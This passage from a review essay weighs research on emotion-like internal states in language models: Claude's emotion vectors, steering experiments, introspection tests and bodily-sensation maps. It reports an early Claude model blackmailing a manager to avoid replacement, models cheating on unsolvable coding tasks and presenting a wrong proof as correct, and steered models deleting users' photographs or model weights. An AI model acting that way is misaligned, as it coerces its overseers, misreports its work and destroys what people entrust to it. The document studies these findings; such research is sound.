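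These maps may partly record what people have learned from language. *Where is emotional feeling felt in the body?* points out that the word "disgust" produces much the same map as a disgusting film, although reading the word probably doesn't make anyone feel disgusted. People may be drawing on a shared idea of disgust in both cases. *A Tripartite Framework for Understanding the Embodied Mind* (2025) lists signals from the body, an urge to act, and figures of speech as possible sources of the maps. A text-only model could learn the figures of speech, so reproducing the maps would not show that it knows anything beyond what people write.

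*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) examines bodily sensations that people have less reason to write about. In an earlier study, more than 500 people rated the beauty of photographs from a set of 347 and reported their emotions and any sensations in seven parts of the body. Abe and colleagues showed the pictures to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked them similar questions.

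The models agreed with people fairly well about beauty. They rated the pictures about 1.3 points higher than people did on a nine-point scale, but people's ratings differed more from each other's than from the models'. The models also matched people on most emotions. Both reported more joy and satisfaction for beautiful pictures, and more disgust and anxiety for ugly ones.

The models' reports of bodily sensations did not match people's. People felt beautiful pictures in the upper abdomen and, on average, nowhere else. Most of the models did not link beauty to the upper abdomen, and instead reported weaker sensations in the hands and feet for beautiful pictures. For exciting pictures, people reported stronger sensations only in the lower abdomen, while the models often reported them all over the body. The three models also disagreed with one another, which suggests they were guessing.

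GPT-4o did well at rating how strongly words relate to the inner sense of the body, so the two results seem to conflict. They probably differ because the tasks ask for different things. Anyone who has read about hunger can say that it is felt inside the body, but few people write down where in the body they feel a photograph of a lake. The comparison also depends on the human result being sound, and the link between beauty and the upper abdomen comes from a single study.

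### Emotion vectors in Claude

Evidence about internal states comes mainly from an Anthropic study published in April 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors that correspond to particular emotions.

They started with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and 100 story topics, such as a neighbour putting up a fence. For each combination Claude wrote 12 short stories about a character who felt the emotion, without using the word itself or any direct synonym. That makes 205,200 stories. They then ran the stories through Claude, recorded its internal vectors at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and averaged them over each emotion's stories. The emotion vector is the difference between that average and the average over all the emotions:

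v(fear) = average(fear stories) − average(all stories).

Suppose Claude's vectors had only two numbers, and their average was (3, 5) for the fear stories and (1, 5) for all the stories. Then v(fear) is (3, 5) − (1, 5) = (2, 0). The second number is high for every story, perhaps because it encodes that the text is fiction, and the subtraction removes it. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed directions along which Claude's vectors vary a lot in ordinary, unemotional conversations. To measure how active "fear" is at a point in a new text, they computed how far Claude's vector at that point extends in the direction of v(fear).

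One test changed only the dose in a message from a user who has taken Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and wants help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the doses, but in the late layers the "terrified" vector was much more active for the higher one. The user sounds cheerful at both doses, so the vector was tracking the danger rather than the tone.

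Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect choices. They wrote 64 activities, asked Claude which it preferred in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and turned the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The more active the "blissful" vector was while Claude read an activity, the higher the activity's rating tended to be (r = .71). For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −.74.

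The researchers then steered Claude by adding an emotion vector while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' Elo ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, those that correlated most strongly with preference also shifted it the most (r = .85).

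This resembles an experiment on mood. The researchers caused a state unrelated to the activity, and Claude's judgment of the activity changed with it. But they added the vector at the words that described the activity, so they may have changed what the activity seemed to involve. With the bliss vector added, Claude may have read "Format data into spreadsheets" as describing a pleasant task. They also did not test for discounting, the step that made Schwarz and Clore's study informative.

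The vectors also influenced behaviour outside the preference test. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that a manager plans to replace it and that the manager is having an affair. In this role, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22% of trials normally, 72% with the "desperate" vector added and 0% with the "calm" vector added. On programming problems that had no honest solution, adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more often, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its text.

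### How long the states last

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors are mostly "locally scoped", meaning that they follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. A person who gets bad news, by contrast, usually stays sad for a while, even when reading something cheerful. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter summary of the work, gives the example of Claude writing a story. The vectors follow the character's emotions during the story and may go back to Claude's own afterwards.

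The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on conversations in which a speaker had one of 15 emotions but sometimes hid it or talked about something else. Its accuracy was 39% to 83%, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents the probe responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations.

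That doesn't rule out something that functions as a lasting mood. A language model can use attention to look back at any earlier part of a conversation, so it can recompute an emotion when needed instead of maintaining it. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that it may be wrong to expect persistence from such a system. The difference could still matter for reasoning. The nurse's unease persists after she has forgotten what caused it, so she can learn something from it that she could no longer learn by rereading the notes. A model that recomputes its unease from the text is limited to the information in that text.

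### Whether the vectors are emotions

The existence of the vectors is weak evidence by itself. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a test of a much simpler method, in which each word has the same vector, or list of numbers, wherever it occurs. The researchers took 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model from Anthropic's prompt, and averaged the word vectors in each story. Given one story about a particular emotion and one about a different emotion, the method correctly identified which was which 84% to 88% of the time. A story about desperation may not contain the word "desperate", but it still contains words like "eviction" and "begged". Sofroniew and colleagues expected this result and base their case on steering, which the test doesn't address.

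In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), Hiranya Peiris, a Cambridge astrophysicist, accepts that steering works but doubts that emotion drives the behaviour. She suggests that the model represents situations, such as an agent running out of options, and that emotion vectors pick up part of this because people describe such situations in emotional language. In one episode that Anthropic reported, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during the attempts and dropped when the model settled on a trivial shortcut. Then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a wrong proof.

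Peiris finds the satisfaction odd if the vectors are emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But people's emotions also depend on how they see their situation, and a student who wrongly believes she has finished a proof is satisfied too. The two hypotheses are therefore closer than they look. Peiris's proposed test is still a good one. Anthropic had studied episodes in which the model concealed a violation, but it used a different tool and did not report the emotion vectors. If those vectors stay flat during these episodes, they miss part of what drives the model's behavior.

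In June 2026, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argued in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the vectors look more like concepts of emotions than emotions. They say that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how the whole system responds to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to run for as long as the danger lasts. They see some evidence of interpretation in Claude but none of reorganisation, because the network performs the same fixed computation whatever the emotion.

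That last argument is too strong. The sequence of operations is fixed, but the attention weights depend on the vectors, so adding an emotion vector can change which words the model draws on. A model that reasons in writing can also vary how long it reasons. According to Peiris, Anthropic found that steering Mythos Preview with emotion vectors changed how much it deliberated before taking destructive actions, with negative emotions making it deliberate more. That is roughly the kind of change in processing that Goldenberg and Gross ask for. Nobody has shown that a model's attention narrows under "fear" as a person's does, or that the change lasts. Goldenberg and Gross do not require a body, and would accept emotions in a machine that met their standard.

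Another objection, from *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026), is that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a character in a story. The Anthropic results support this. Claude used separate directions for the speaker's emotion and the other party's, but it used them in the same way for the user, the assistant and two invented people, and nothing marked any of these emotions as Claude's own.

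Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the assistant is itself a character, and that whatever represents its emotions affects what it does. Calling this just role-play does not make the blackmail less real. Their answer is good if the aim is to predict behaviour, but weaker for reasoning from feelings, because the nurse's unease is useful only if it responds to what she herself has noticed.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a state that belongs to the model itself. They compared sentences about pain with sentences about fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other controls, and extracted a "pain" direction from each of 25 open models. The pain direction responded when a conversation involved harm to the model, such as humiliation, but not when a user described suffering. The fear direction did the opposite. This is the best evidence against the idea that such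 states only describe other people, but it may not be robust, since Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found the same pattern in some early and middle layers of three models and the reverse in the late layers.

Steering with the pain direction made two Qwen models with some extra training much more likely to press a button that, according to its description, would delete a user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights. They pressed it in 51% to 94% of trials with the direction, even when offered nothing in return, and in at most 5% without it. An animal in pain tries to make the pain stop, but Tagliabue and colleagues think the direction mostly disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm, so it doesn't work much like pain.

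### Whether a model can consult its own state

A state can change a model's choices without the model having any access to that state. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, set stricter conditions for introspective awareness in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A model's report about an internal state must be accurate, and the state must cause the report. The model must not infer the state by rereading its own output, as a person might infer from their own sharp email that they are angry. It must also register the state before putting it into words.

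To test this, Lindsey added the vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, while Claude handled an unrelated request, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models named the concept in about a fifth of trials. Open models seem less able to do this. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two large open models could often tell that something had changed but were poor at identifying the concept, and tended to guess "apple". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traces such reports to internal components that influence whether a model reports a change and where in the text it locates the change.

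Other kinds of self-knowledge are just as uneven. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that, after training, predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, so it had some information that an observer lacked. But models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no more closely than they matched other models' probabilities.

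Ferrara ran the test closest to the question here, using the pain direction. Three open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, answered neutral questions while the direction was active. Ferrara then asked them whether anything had changed, offering pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional change and nothing as answers. Steering also alters what a model writes, so Ferrara asked the same questions with the altered text but no steering. Whatever a model could report only with steering must have come from the state itself.

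The largest model never named the pain in 2,880 steered trials. The other models named it only with one wording at the highest dose, in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. Keeping the steering direction active while the model answered made little difference at the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used.

Although the models could not say which state they were in, a probe could tell pain from sadness in their vectors with 98% to 100% accuracy, and the two smaller models learned to report the state perfectly after a little training. The state also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the largest model deleted the photographs 80% to 83% of the time under pain and 16% to 29% under sadness. These are fairly small models from 2024, and larger ones may do better.

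People often can't say what is influencing them either, so a model's failure to report an influence is not decisive. Schwarz and Clore's callers presumably did not think of the rain until somebody mentioned it. Their mood seemed to serve as evidence because they stopped relying on it once they knew its source. None of the studies described here shows a model doing this. Nautilus interviewed Magdalena Wekenborg about a 2026 study that induced states such as sadness in chatbots and found the same bias in how they completed sentences. This again shows an influence, and the chatbots may only have been matching the tone of the conversation that induced the sadness, if it was still in their input.

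An experiment could combine the methods by steering a model towards unease and asking it whether a set of invoices looks fraudulent. If the steering made the model more likely to call them fraudulent, researchers would tell it that they had altered its internal activity and ask again. Its answer should move back towards the one it gave without steering only if it had used the unease as evidence, rather than being biased by it.

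The state would also have to carry useful information. In a suggestive example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user asked Claude to check a contract "I attached", but there was no attachment. The "surprised" vector jumped as Claude worked out that the file was missing. Other models have missed this kind of omission and described images that nobody had sent them. Peirce held that surprise sets off abduction. If suppressing the "surprised" vector made Claude miss the absent contract, the state would be playing part of the role that surprise plays in a person. But in this example, the vector may only have followed a conclusion that Claude had already reached.

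### Batteries, broken legs and token budgets

Zare's other objection is that human emotions regulate a body. Fear and hunger concern something the person could lose. A system without a biological body would meet Zare's condition if some internal variable, such as battery charge, affected whether it could keep running, and if it monitored that variable and changed its behaviour accordingly.

Researchers have built simple versions of this for decades. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave it a mathematical form, in which an agent has a target level for some internal variable and is rewarded for getting closer to it. In a simple case with a battery, the drive is the square of the shortfall,

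D = (target − charge)²,

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. With a target of 100, charging from 30 to 50 reduces D from 4,900 to 2,500, a reward of 2,400. Charging from 80 to 100 is worth only 400. The same 20 units of charge are worth six times as much to the depleted agent, much as food is worth more to someone hungry.

Some robots also reason from bodily signals. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that started without a model of its own shape. It made a movement, recorded how far its body tilted, and generated several models of its body that could explain the tilt. It then chose the next movement that would best distinguish between those models. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and worked out a new way to walk.

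This is abduction from a sensation. The robot simulated the tilt that each possible body would produce and compared it with the tilt it measured, just as the man woken by a thump compared imagined sounds with the one he remembered. The robot had no language and could form hypotheses only about its own body. A language model can form hypotheses about almost anything, but it has no body whose tilt it could measure.

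Someone could connect a language model to a machine's battery by typing "battery at 12%" into the model's input. Zare anticipates the objection that this should be enough if the number really guides what the model does. Zare's reply is that the sentence can be wrong or the model can ignore it, whereas an empty battery stops the machine either way. On this view, a text-based system could qualify only if a variable such as battery charge limited what it could do, regardless of the text.

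Language models already have one variable a bit like this, because they can process only a limited number of tokens in a session. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" vector became active during a long programming session, when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Running out of tokens would have ended or interrupted the work whatever Claude wrote, so the limit meets part of Zare's condition. But Claude was probably responding to a number it had read, as it did to the dose of painkiller. Researchers could check by showing it a false count. If the vector's activity tracked the displayed count rather than the real one, Claude would be reasoning from a report about its own condition, as it does from a patient's description of pain.
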